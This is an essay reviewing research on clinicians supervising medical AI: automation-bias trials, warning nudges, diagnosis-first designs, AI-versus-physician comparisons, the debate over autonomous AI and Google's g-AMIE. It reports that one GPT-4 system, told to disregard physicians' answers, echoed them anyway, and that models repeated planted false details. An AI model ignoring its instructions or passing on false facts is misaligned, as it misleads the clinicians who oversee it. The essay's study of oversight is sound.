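In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult or ignore recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. The control group's recommendations had no planted errors.

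*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (2026), by the physician Azra Bihorac, retells one vignette from the trial's supplement. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids and difficulty swallowing, and she grew weaker over the course of each day. Blood tests had found antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation instead gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. It cited as evidence an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in the muscles, but the case the physicians were reading did not include one.

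A physician could catch this error by noticing that the drooping eyelids, the daily pattern and above all the antibodies fit myasthenia gravis far better than ALS. She could also catch it without any knowledge of neurology, by looking for the electromyogram and finding it missing. But an abnormal electromyogram would be a good reason to consider ALS, and a physician short of time might assume she had overlooked the result. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's entry in a public register, describes the planted errors as subtle but clinically significant ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

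Three physicians scored the responses without knowing which group each came from. Responses earned credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, the final choice and the next steps. The control group averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The control group also scored higher on the leading diagnosis alone (90.5% against 76.1%).

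These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation lowered performance. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained planted errors. If both groups performed the same on the other three cases, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points implies a drop of about 23 points on the altered ones. Also, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians in the average may never have seen the false advice.

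### Whether the effect is specific to AI

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the general effect of wrong information. A physician who read about the same imaginary electromyogram in a colleague's referral letter might also have diagnosed ALS. All the wrong information in the trial came from ChatGPT, so the results cannot show whether physicians trusted it because it came from a machine.

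Another control group could receive the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but be told they were a human colleague's opinion. If these physicians scored as badly as those who thought the advice came from AI, the trial would have measured a general weakness for plausible misinformation. If they scored better, the difference would be the part of the effect due to automation. Jabbour and colleagues came close to making this comparison, since their last vignette included advice from a hypothetical colleague, but that advice was always correct.

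The trial also needed a group with no advice. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), Lahore University of Management Sciences' plan for the study, lists only two groups, both with access to ChatGPT. The difference between their results therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Jabbour and colleagues measured a baseline without advice, which makes it possible to separate the two. Without heatmaps, accuracy was 14.2 points lower with the biased model than with the standard one, and 2.9 of those points were the benefit of the standard model's advice.

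A physician who passes on a false diagnosis of ALS has failed as a supervisor, whatever made her believe it. Why she believed it matters more for choosing a remedy. Teaching physicians about the weaknesses of AI might help if they trust machines too much. If they accept any fluent and confident text, they need to make a habit of checking each claim against the patient's record, whoever wrote it.

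### Errors in drafted messages

Many US health systems now use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages, which a clinician edits and sends. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this work with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area, as PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes. The physicians reviewed 18 drafts, of which four contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

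- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts. At least 13 of the 20 (65%) missed each one, and only one physician dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% sent a given erroneous draft unchanged, so many physicians must have edited a draft and left the error in it. A hospital that counts edits as evidence of careful review would therefore overestimate how well its physicians check drafts.

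Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

Even so, this review was better than none. Each physician corrected an average of 1.3 of the four erroneous drafts. They would have had to introduce errors into nearly one in ten of the 14 sound drafts to cancel that gain, which seems unlikely when the usual change is a reworded sentence. The simulation cannot show how physicians would have done without AI. Some might have given outdated vaccine advice in their own messages, but a physician reading a child's symptoms without a draft seems less likely to have replied only about stomach viruses.

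### Training

The physicians in Pakistan had more training in AI than most doctors receive, but planted errors still lowered their scores. As Bihorac points out, the trial can't show how much the training helped, because everyone in it took the course. Untrained physicians might have done far worse with the same errors.

*Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, describes a flight simulator experiment in which researchers told some participants about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. Those participants did better than a control group. In another simulation, people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Two-person crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone, which suggests that hospitals may not be able to fix weak review by adding a second signature.

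A trial in medicine would need trained and untrained physicians, with sound and flawed advice given in each group. It should count how often physicians override sound advice as well as how often they catch errors.

### Nudges from other AI models

A warning can appear beside the recommendation, so that physicians don't have to remember it from a course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw two cues, or "nudges".

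The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a traffic light for the specific case. Three AI models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models were completely confident. A standard safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

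Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best direct evidence for any of these remedies, and the gain is about half the size of the loss in Qazi and colleagues' trial. The comparison is rough, because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and the interval runs from a trivial benefit to a very large one. The physicians received both cues together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. My guess is that the traffic light matters more.

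The traffic light is a second AI check, so its accuracy depends on the models behind it. Another model has a fair chance of spotting an error that researchers inserted, such as an electromyogram that is not in the case. A mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself may be harder to catch, because other models can make the same one, and one of the three raters was the same GPT-5.1 that supplied the recommendations. If the raters share the mistake, a green light could make a physician less careful than no light at all. A trial using errors the models made on their own would test this.

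### Committing to an opinion first

Another proposal is for clinicians to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, so that they can compare the two. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical websites, then entered their answers into the system and could revise them. In both groups, the system could summarise where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed.

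The physicians who committed to their own answers before seeing the AI's analysis averaged 75% beforehand and 82% afterward. Those who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score closest to a clinical decision, the physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

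Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, so their trial shows what physicians lose by committing to an answer first when the advice is mostly good, but not how much this protects them when the advice is bad. The protection appears incomplete. Among the physicians who committed first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI but fell in 12.

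When physicians committed to their diagnoses first, their answers also influenced the AI, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them and 3% of the time when it had not. A physician who has made a mistake may then receive what looks like independent confirmation of it. The obvious fix is to keep both opinions hidden until each is complete, and Bihorac suggests that hospitals ask for a demonstration of this before they buy a diagnostic tool.

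Bihorac describes an experiment that comes closer to testing whether committing to a judgment first protects against errors. In it, 48 physicians listened to recordings of heart sounds while an AI system became progressively less reliable. Giving their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy. For now, the case for committing first rests more on the reasonable idea that people need their own opinion to check the AI's advice against than on evidence that doing so catches errors.

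### From vignettes to clinics

Random assignment lets these experiments show that wrong advice causes worse decisions. They cannot show how often this happens in a clinic, because the researchers chose how many errors to plant. The error rate was 50% for the altered group's recommendations in Qazi and colleagues' trial, 30% for the later suggestions in the mammography experiment, and 22% for the drafted messages. By comparison, Mass General Brigham researchers judged 7% of message drafts from GPT-4, now an old model, unsafe to send unedited.

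The mix of good and bad advice determines whether a tool helps overall. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the standard model without heatmaps raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. If those effects held in practice, the tool would improve average accuracy as long as biased predictions made up less than about a fifth of cases. Some patients could still be seriously harmed. For example, a model that overdiagnoses pneumonia in people over 80 could raise a hospital's average accuracy while making care worse for its oldest patients.

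Rarer errors may also be harder to catch, because one bad recommendation a month would not make a physician suspicious the way three in an hour could. Time pressure would probably make errors even harder to catch, as the editorial published with Jabbour and colleagues' paper warned, according to AuntMinnieEurope. For both reasons, the experiments could overstate how well supervisors catch errors in practice.

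Other features of the experiments could make supervisors look worse. Nobody is harmed if a participant gets a vignette wrong, and a participant cannot examine the patient or call a colleague. Clinicians at work can also ignore the AI. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, who used only 19.4% of the drafts AI produced for them. Errors in unused drafts don't reach patients, but the usage figures don't show whether clinicians discarded the dangerous drafts or merely the long-winded ones.

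Planted errors may also differ in kind from natural ones. Researchers often plant mistakes that a competent physician should be able to recognise, but the physicians in the Madrid consultations independently made many of the same mistakes as the AI. Experiments with planted errors might therefore overestimate how many natural errors a supervisor could correct.

Review can work very well when the reviewer has something reliable to check against. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common enough for reviewers to expect them, and a reviewer can compare a dictated note with what the clinician said. Omissions are harder to find because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. The physicians who approved the message about stomach viruses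 faced that difficulty, because every sentence in the draft could be true while the child still needed to go to hospital.

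## Comparisons of AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together

Researchers test whether patients would do better if nobody checked an AI system by giving the same cases to clinicians alone, to the AI alone and to clinicians who can use the AI. Experiments with planted errors show only how clinicians respond when the AI is wrong. Three-way comparisons are therefore central to the strongest published case against the supervising professional.

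### The argument for removing the supervisor

Emanuel made that case in the journal *JAMA* in August 2026 with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania; Neal Khosla, who runs a virtual clinic; and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* starts with five mental tasks in medicine: getting information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at all five. They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving quickly, while physicians who rely on it may lose skill.

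Their next premise is that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than humans and AI together. A physician who stays in the loop to correct the AI's errors will therefore probably make care worse.

In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Southwick (2026) quotes Emanuel's example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, which leaves a physician far more chances to introduce an error than to find one. By the break-even formula, a supervisor who corrected 40% of this AI's errors would still add more errors than they removed if they overrode more than about one in 2,500 of its correct outputs.

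Emanuel and co-authors give algorithm aversion and deskilling as reasons to expect harmful overrides. They say algorithm aversion appears in about 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes their comparison with chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of humans and computers.

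From this they forecast that superior autonomous AI will likely be ready for real medical work in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". But Emanuel told Southwick that regulation, liability and payment all need to be settled before it is widely used.

The authors list substantial caveats, according to Medical Economics. Most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and a few recent studies found that physicians matched or beat AI, for instance in diagnosing an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. AI models still behave unpredictably on some deliberately difficult tests, and robots cannot yet deliver a baby or perform a colonoscopy on their own. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) adds that the authors exempt radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians and where the authors think the two work best together. Even in radiology, the pairing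 may work less well than they think, since radiologists made poor use of good predictions in Agarwal and co-authors' experiment.

Two of the four authors stand to gain if their argument prevails. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care provider, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and he would welcome an unconflicted rebuttal to each. A financial interest is a reason to check the authors' judgment calls closely, such as which studies to count, though it does not make their argument wrong.

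The American Medical Association rejected the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many people would say no, but that does not show which arrangement makes fewer mistakes.

### Whether a weaker partner can still help

A supervisor who is worse than the AI overall can still improve its results if she is right in some cases where it is wrong and can tell which ones they are. The premise about combinations therefore doesn't follow from the AI being better.

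Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and a physician working alone makes 250, but she is right in 40 of the 100 cases the AI gets wrong. If she always chose correctly between her answer and the AI's, 60 errors would remain, compared with 100 if she always accepted the AI's answer and 250 if she always used her own.

A real supervisor would fall between these extremes. If she intervenes only when she is sure, she might correct 25 errors and add ten, leaving 85. If she intervenes freely, she might correct 35 and add 60, leaving 125. Her accuracy is the same in both cases, so comparing AI alone with physicians alone cannot show which kind of supervisor a hospital would get.

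In chess, too, computers were beating the best humans years before they surpassed the best teams of humans and computers, according to the dates in Medical Economics. During at least part of that time, a human who would have lost to the computer could still improve its play. Chess therefore supports the view that the human eventually becomes a hindrance, but not that this happens as soon as the computer becomes the better player.

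Medicine could take more or less time than chess. Both partners in a chess team see the whole board, whereas a physician may know something about the patient that the AI does not, which gives her more to contribute. But the chess teams chose to specialise in working with computers, and most physicians have had no comparable practice.

### Three trials with all three arms

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, tabulates three randomised studies that report results for physicians, AI and the two together.

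Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians six diagnostic vignettes based on real patients and let half of them use GPT-4. Physicians earned credit for their final answer and for their reasoning, including the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. In a second trial, Goh and colleagues (2025) tested 92 physicians on management decisions (what to do for the patient) in five vignettes. The researchers revealed the information in stages and scored the decisions against a marking scheme.

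McDuff and colleagues (2025) used 302 case conferences published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are detailed and notoriously hard to diagnose. Twenty internal medicine physicians listed possible diagnoses, with or without help from a version of Google's PaLM 2 adapted for medicine. A list counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the first ten.

| Trial | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead that physicians gained |
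|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh 2024, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh 2025, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff 2025, list of ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between physicians alone and AI alone closed when physicians had access to the AI. Access to GPT-4 closed two points of an 18-point gap in the first trial and 7.3 points of an eight-point gap in the second.

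Physicians with AI did not beat the AI alone in any of the three trials, so the trials do not support the old assumption that a human and a computer together do best. Their support for the stronger claim, that adding a human worsens the AI's results, is much less consistent. The gap in the management trial is 0.7 points on five vignettes, which is too small to show that physicians made anything worse. The gap in the 2024 trial is large, but GPT-4's 92% comes from only six cases.

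The scores also measure different things. A list of ten possible diagnoses is useful to a physician who is stuck, but even a good list may put the right one ninth, and someone still has to choose from it before treating the patient. A high score for reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct final diagnosis, and in the clinic a correct diagnosis may serve the patient well even if the reasoning behind it is thin.

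The trials used GPT-4 and PaLM 2, 2023 models that developers have since replaced several times. They are still useful evidence of how physicians use a capable adviser, but their figures for AI alone are a poor guide to how current models perform.

### Using AI as an aid and supervising it

All three studies tested AI as an aid that physicians could consult before writing their own answers. A supervising professional instead receives the AI's finished answer and decides whether to change it.

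The difference determines whose answer stands when the physician does nothing. A physician who ignores an AI aid keeps her own answer and scores about what she would have scored without it, while a supervisor who approves everything lets the AI's answer stand. In Goh and colleagues' first trial, a supervisor who approved all of GPT-4's answers without reading them would have scored 92%. To lower that score to 76%, she would have had to introduce many errors into correct work.

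Physicians using an AI aid may also never see its best answer. A physician who types a short question about a drug interaction gets a reply about the interaction, whereas the AI-alone arm measures the model's response to the whole case. So part of the gap between 76% and 92% may reflect good advice that physicians never saw because they didn't ask for it. The rest reflects advice they saw and rejected, and only that part bears directly on supervision.

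Presentation probably matters too. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians who saw the AI's full analysis first did much better than the others did unaided. Seeing the analysis first is closer to supervision, although these physicians still wrote the final answer themselves.

Emanuel and co-authors apply the results of such experiments to humans "in (or on) the loop to correct AI errors", which requires separate evidence. Some exists, since dermatologists and endoscopists have rejected correct advice in studies, and a supervisor could well do the same. But people may be more willing to keep their own wrong answer than to overrule someone else's correct one, and a trial in which there was nothing to override can't be used to measure the rate of wrong overrides.

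A direct test using cases like Goh and colleagues' would be inexpensive. One group of physicians would receive the AI's completed answers, which would stand unless the physicians changed them, and a second group would see the same answers as optional advice. The difference between the groups would show how far the results of existing trials apply to supervision.

### Newer models against physicians

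Later studies mostly compare AI with physicians directly, without testing the two together. In the most prominent, published in *Science* (2026), Brodeur and colleagues ran six experiments with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. This study is separate from the one with real patients in Boston. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports three of the results.

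| Measure | Physicians | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Management reasoning score | 34% | 89% |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 97% |
| Exact or nearly exact diagnosis at emergency triage | 55.3% | 67.1% |

The physicians' management and diagnosis scores are close to those in Goh and colleagues' trials. If the cases were similarly difficult, the AI's management score roughly doubled between GPT-4 and o1. That weakens the most encouraging result of the three-way comparisons, that physicians with GPT-4 nearly matched GPT-4 alone on management. Those physicians had only eight points to gain, and it is much less certain that physicians with o1 would have risen from 34% to nearly 89%.

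The triage experiment used 76 real emergency patients. o1 and two attending physicians gave second opinions from the written record, and two other physicians judged these without knowing which came from the AI. The percentages correspond to 51 correct or nearly correct diagnoses for o1 and 42 for the physicians. That lead of nine patients is meaningful, but much smaller than o1's lead on the vignettes.

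Adam Rodman, a physician who worked on the study, told Narang (2026) that it showed the models' diagnostic performance was not just an artefact of testing them on vignettes. He added that deploying the models would not necessarily change patient care, and compared their role to a second pair of eyes. Emergency physicians also have to decide who needs immediate treatment and who can go home, and a correct diagnosis is only part of that decision.

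The *JAMA* article also cites a result for OpenAI's o3, which put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of 302 of those cases. McDuff and colleagues' study also had 20 physicians and 302 cases, but its physicians scored 44.4% when the correct diagnosis could be anywhere in their top ten. The 302 cases are probably the same, and if so, much of the difference between 15.9% and 44.4% comes from the scoring.

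Microsoft's diagnostic system shows how much the conditions of a comparison matter. The system simulates a panel of physicians who ask for information step by step and order tests within a budget. Medical Economics reports that, across 56 difficult cases, it was correct about four times as often as physicians and spent 19.1% less per case. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, puts its advantage at more than double. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) describes the work as peer-reviewed and the savings as estimates from a simulation. In the comparison Medical Economics describes, the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A generalist facing a rare disease would normally use all of these or refer the patient to a specialist, so the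 fourfold figure overstates what patients would gain.

None of these comparisons includes a supervisor, so they cannot show whether one helps. But they are relevant to the error rate in the break-even formula. If current models make far fewer errors than GPT-4 did, it is harder for a supervisor to break even.

### Reviews that pool many experiments

The broadest evidence on combining humans and AI is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. The combination did better than humans alone when the humans were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

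Sorting experiments by whether the AI or the humans did better can bias such an analysis slightly against combinations. If an AI beats humans in an experiment partly by luck, its score is too high, and the combination looks worse by comparison. But the same bias applies to the experiments that humans won, and there the combination still did better than humans alone, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups of experiments. A simpler explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging advice about it.

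The pattern is an average across 106 experiments, most of which may not have involved medicine, so it cannot show what will happen with a given task. Still, a hospital that keeps a supervisor over an AI with a better record than its physicians should have some reason to think its case is an exception.

A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies concluded that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone or whichever partner was better. Medical Economics describes this as similar to the meta-analysis, but it is a weaker finding. A team that does no better than the AI wastes the physician's time, though a hospital might accept that to have someone accountable. It should not accept a team that does worse than the AI, because that harms patients.

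Emanuel and co-authors dismiss another meta-analysis, of 83 studies, that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Epocrates points out that newer models have also replaced the ones in their own evidence. Treating the two sets of evidence differently is mostly justified when comparing AI with physicians, because a newer model might win where an older one lost, and a better model should still win where an older one won.

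That reasoning does not extend to physicians and AI working together. A newer model might give clearer explanations or indicate its uncertainty more reliably, which would help a physician choose when to intervene. It might also be so persuasive that she stops checking its answers. Results from 2023 models don't show which would happen, so the paper's claims about the combination rest on older evidence than its claims about AI alone.

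### Cases that someone has already prepared

Robert Wachter, a physician, is the most prominent opponent of Emanuel and his co-authors. In his book *A Giant Leap*, he argues that the best care will come from physicians with AI, and that AI on its own will be medicine's "economy class". Yet the two sides agree on a good deal. In his first reply, "On Straw Men and Doormen", Wachter accepted that AI given a curated set of facts will often beat humans, and that "we doctors may sometimes get in the way". He and Emanuel had also joined a call to license clinical AI much as states license doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*.

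Wachter objects that patients often don't know which details matter, so someone has to draw out the relevant ones. He cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately from laypeople's descriptions than from written vignettes.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply, dated 2 September 2026, appears in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They say that the laypeople in the Oxford study were describing someone else's symptoms, and that Google's AMIE has questioned actors playing patients better than physicians did. They also cite a study of 461 virtual visits with real patients, in which an AI interviewed the patients and recommended better treatment than the physicians did, even though the physicians could see the AI's recommendations.

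A reader comment under Prasad's post takes the objection further. Before a model sees a vignette, an expert has assembled the facts, checked them and removed the contradictions, so the physician in the trial has no false information to correct. In a real record, a mistaken diagnosis from ten years ago may reappear in every later note. The commenter describes a live record that showed one patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. The comment also cites an experiment in which researchers planted one false detail in the clinical material, and leading AI models repeated it or elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of their outputs.

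If this is right, three-way trials understate how many errors a supervisor could correct in practice, at least when she can talk to the patient and learn that the old diagnosis was wrong. A physician who reads only the record will probably accept the false detail too, as many physicians in Ihsan Qazi and colleagues' trial seem to have accepted planted errors.

AI has also begun to gather some of the information needed for a diagnosis. The comment cites Hager's study of 2,400 real patients, in which models did far worse when they had to request information themselves. Two years later, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, Ferber and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent question simulated patients and request procedures inside a copy of a hospital record system. On 311 cases, it reached the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for ten physicians. It also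 requested more of the relevant procedures (53.5% versus 38.3%). The study's weakness is that software generated the patients' answers from their discharge summaries, which hospital staff had written after diagnosing them.

Wachter expects AI to learn to make sense of a messy case eventually, so his first objection is about timing. It will stop applying at different times for a telephone consultation about a rash and for an emergency admission with a confused patient and no relatives.

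### Outcomes for patients

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji objects that most of the evidence is about steps in care, such as correct diagnoses or adherence to guidelines, rather than whether patients recovered. Hospitals have measured such steps for decades to try to improve quality, and have learned that better scores do not always mean better care. Ranji cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

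This is a sound objection to any claim that AI-only care is already better for patients. Eric Topol raised a similar objection when he called the argument "unproven", and Emanuel conceded to Southwick that few of the studies took place in real clinics. Emanuel attributed this to a lack of rules covering regulation, liability and payment, which keeps AI-only care from being tried.

Still, the objection also applies to supervisors. The Kenyan system was decision support, so clinicians were using it when the outcome failed to improve. The trial is therefore at least as disappointing for AI with clinicians as for AI alone. And if better diagnosis does not guarantee better outcomes, a physician's approval does not guarantee them either. Both arrangements should be held to the same standard of outcome data.

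The missing outcomes matter more for some tasks than for others. A patient with a heart attack needs the correct diagnosis within hours, whereas a patient with a cold will recover even if the physician names the wrong virus. In insulin dosing, the dose adjustment is closely tied to the patient's result, and the *JAMA* article cites a trial with real patients. Patients whose doses were adjusted by a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial did not compare supervised with unsupervised AI.

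Average scores can also hide the most harmful errors. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes NOHARM, a test in which specialists rated thousands of management options for 100 real consultations. The worst of the 31 language models tested made recommendations with the potential for severe harm in 22.2% of cases, and a model's scores on existing medical tests predicted its safety only moderately well. Physicians make dangerous recommendations too, but these results give a hospital reason to find out which errors its system makes before removing the person who checks for them.

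### Work that accuracy scores leave out

The doormen in Wachter's title refer to a familiar mistake in automation. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may discover only later that he also called taxis, recognised guests and kept strangers out. Wachter thinks Emanuel and co-authors give too little weight to what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and to how likely patients are to keep valuing that work.

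Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that a doorman does not kill anyone, whereas physicians make many deadly mistakes. They cite estimates that 12 million diagnoses a year are wrong and that 15% to 35% of older people living at home receive drugs listed as unsuitable for their age. They also say that people driving cars with automatic safety features kill 70% more people than Waymo's self-driving cars would.

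These figures show that the present standard of care is poor, which strengthens the case for using AI, but they provide little evidence about supervision. A driver with automatic braking is a human with an aid, and the better comparison would be between self-driving cars with and without a trained person ready to take over.

Prasad accepts that comfort and conversation matter but doubts that they require a specialist. He suggests that an hour-long talk about the end of life might take up 5% of an oncologist's week, and that an oncology nurse or palliative care doctor could often have that conversation. He imagines the authors would prefer AI plus a local nurse with a good bedside manner to a trip to a cold clinic office.

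This reply is the most useful for the question of supervision because it separates two jobs that physicians now do together. A nurse can sit with a frightened patient without having any power over the AI's diagnosis. If the work that accuracy scores omit is mostly of this kind, it justifies keeping people in medicine but not having a supervisor review the AI's decisions.

Some of a clinician's work is harder to separate from supervision. A patient may admit to a doctor she trusts that she stopped taking her tablets, which changes the treatment. Someone also has to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one, and the patient may not want what the guideline recommends. Whoever learns such things needs a way to change the plan, and is therefore a supervisor of a sort, with authority that comes from what the patient said rather than from being better at diagnosis.

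Prasad mainly objects that both sides are arguing over a forecast, when useful medical debates concern what to do in clinic tomorrow. But some decisions can't wait until 2030. A student who entered an American medical school this autumn will still be in training then, and her teachers have to decide now what she should learn to do without AI. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need skilled doctors who can manage without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks. Those doctors would need to handle cases regularly without AI, as Ong and colleagues propose, even where the AI would have treated those patients better.

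## Conversational systems tested with and without a supervising clinician

Google's study of g-AMIE, unlike the three-way comparisons, tested what happens when a professional reviews an AI system's finished work. Supervising physicians received completed notes and draft messages, which stayed as written unless the physicians changed them. Other physicians graded the work before and after the changes.

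### How g-AMIE divides the work

g-AMIE, short for "guardrailed AMIE", is the version of AMIE that may not give patients individual advice. Vedadi and colleagues define such advice broadly, so the ban covers tests, referrals and lifestyle changes tailored to the patient as well as diagnoses and drugs. Three programs, or agents, share the work, and all of them run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model.

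The first agent holds the conversation, which has three phases. It starts with broad questions about symptoms, medicines and past illnesses. Once it has enough information to list possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help distinguish between them. With chest pain, for example, it might ask whether the pain comes on with exercise or with a deep breath. Finally, it summarises the information it has gathered, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will see the transcript.

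The second agent rewrites any reply that contains individual advice, up to three times. The researchers added this check because worried patients often ask for a diagnosis, and a system trained to be helpful may give one. When an actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

The third agent turns the transcript into a SOAP note, a standard clinical note with four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and examination findings), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan. It writes the parts in that order, then drafts a message telling the patient the proposed diagnosis and next steps.

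A physician later reviews the case in an interface that Google designed with ten outpatient doctors. The physician then approves the message, with or without edits, or requests a follow-up consultation.

The line between taking a history and giving advice is less clear than this design implies. When three people labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed on only 80%. Questions can also reveal a suspected diagnosis, which a patient may guess after answering several about weight loss and night sweats.

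### Sixty simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in a randomised study with 60 scenarios. Actors played each patient three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 physicians had a median of 4.5 years' experience. Both human groups were barred from giving advice, as g-AMIE was, and wrote their own notes and messages.

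Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, supervised all three groups without knowing whether a person or an AI system had interviewed the patient. A separate panel of 19 physicians then rated the results.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
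| Warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The study used an AI model to assess whether the leading diagnosis was correct, but the physicians' ratings also favoured g-AMIE. The actors preferred it too, including on empathy and listening.

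Vedadi and colleagues stress that the human scores are a poor guide to how these clinicians normally perform. Physicians are used to giving advice as they go, and many learned to test possible diagnoses while taking a history, so the ban on giving advice may have disrupted their reasoning. They received no training for text consultations or for working under the ban, whereas language models are generally good at following written instructions. A good clinician also would not normally ask about every warning symptom on the researchers' list.

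The researchers describe the workflow as centred on AI and warn against using the results to rank the professions. g-AMIE did well at a job designed for it, and physicians might do much better in an ordinary consultation than they did in this study.

### Whether the physicians' edits helped

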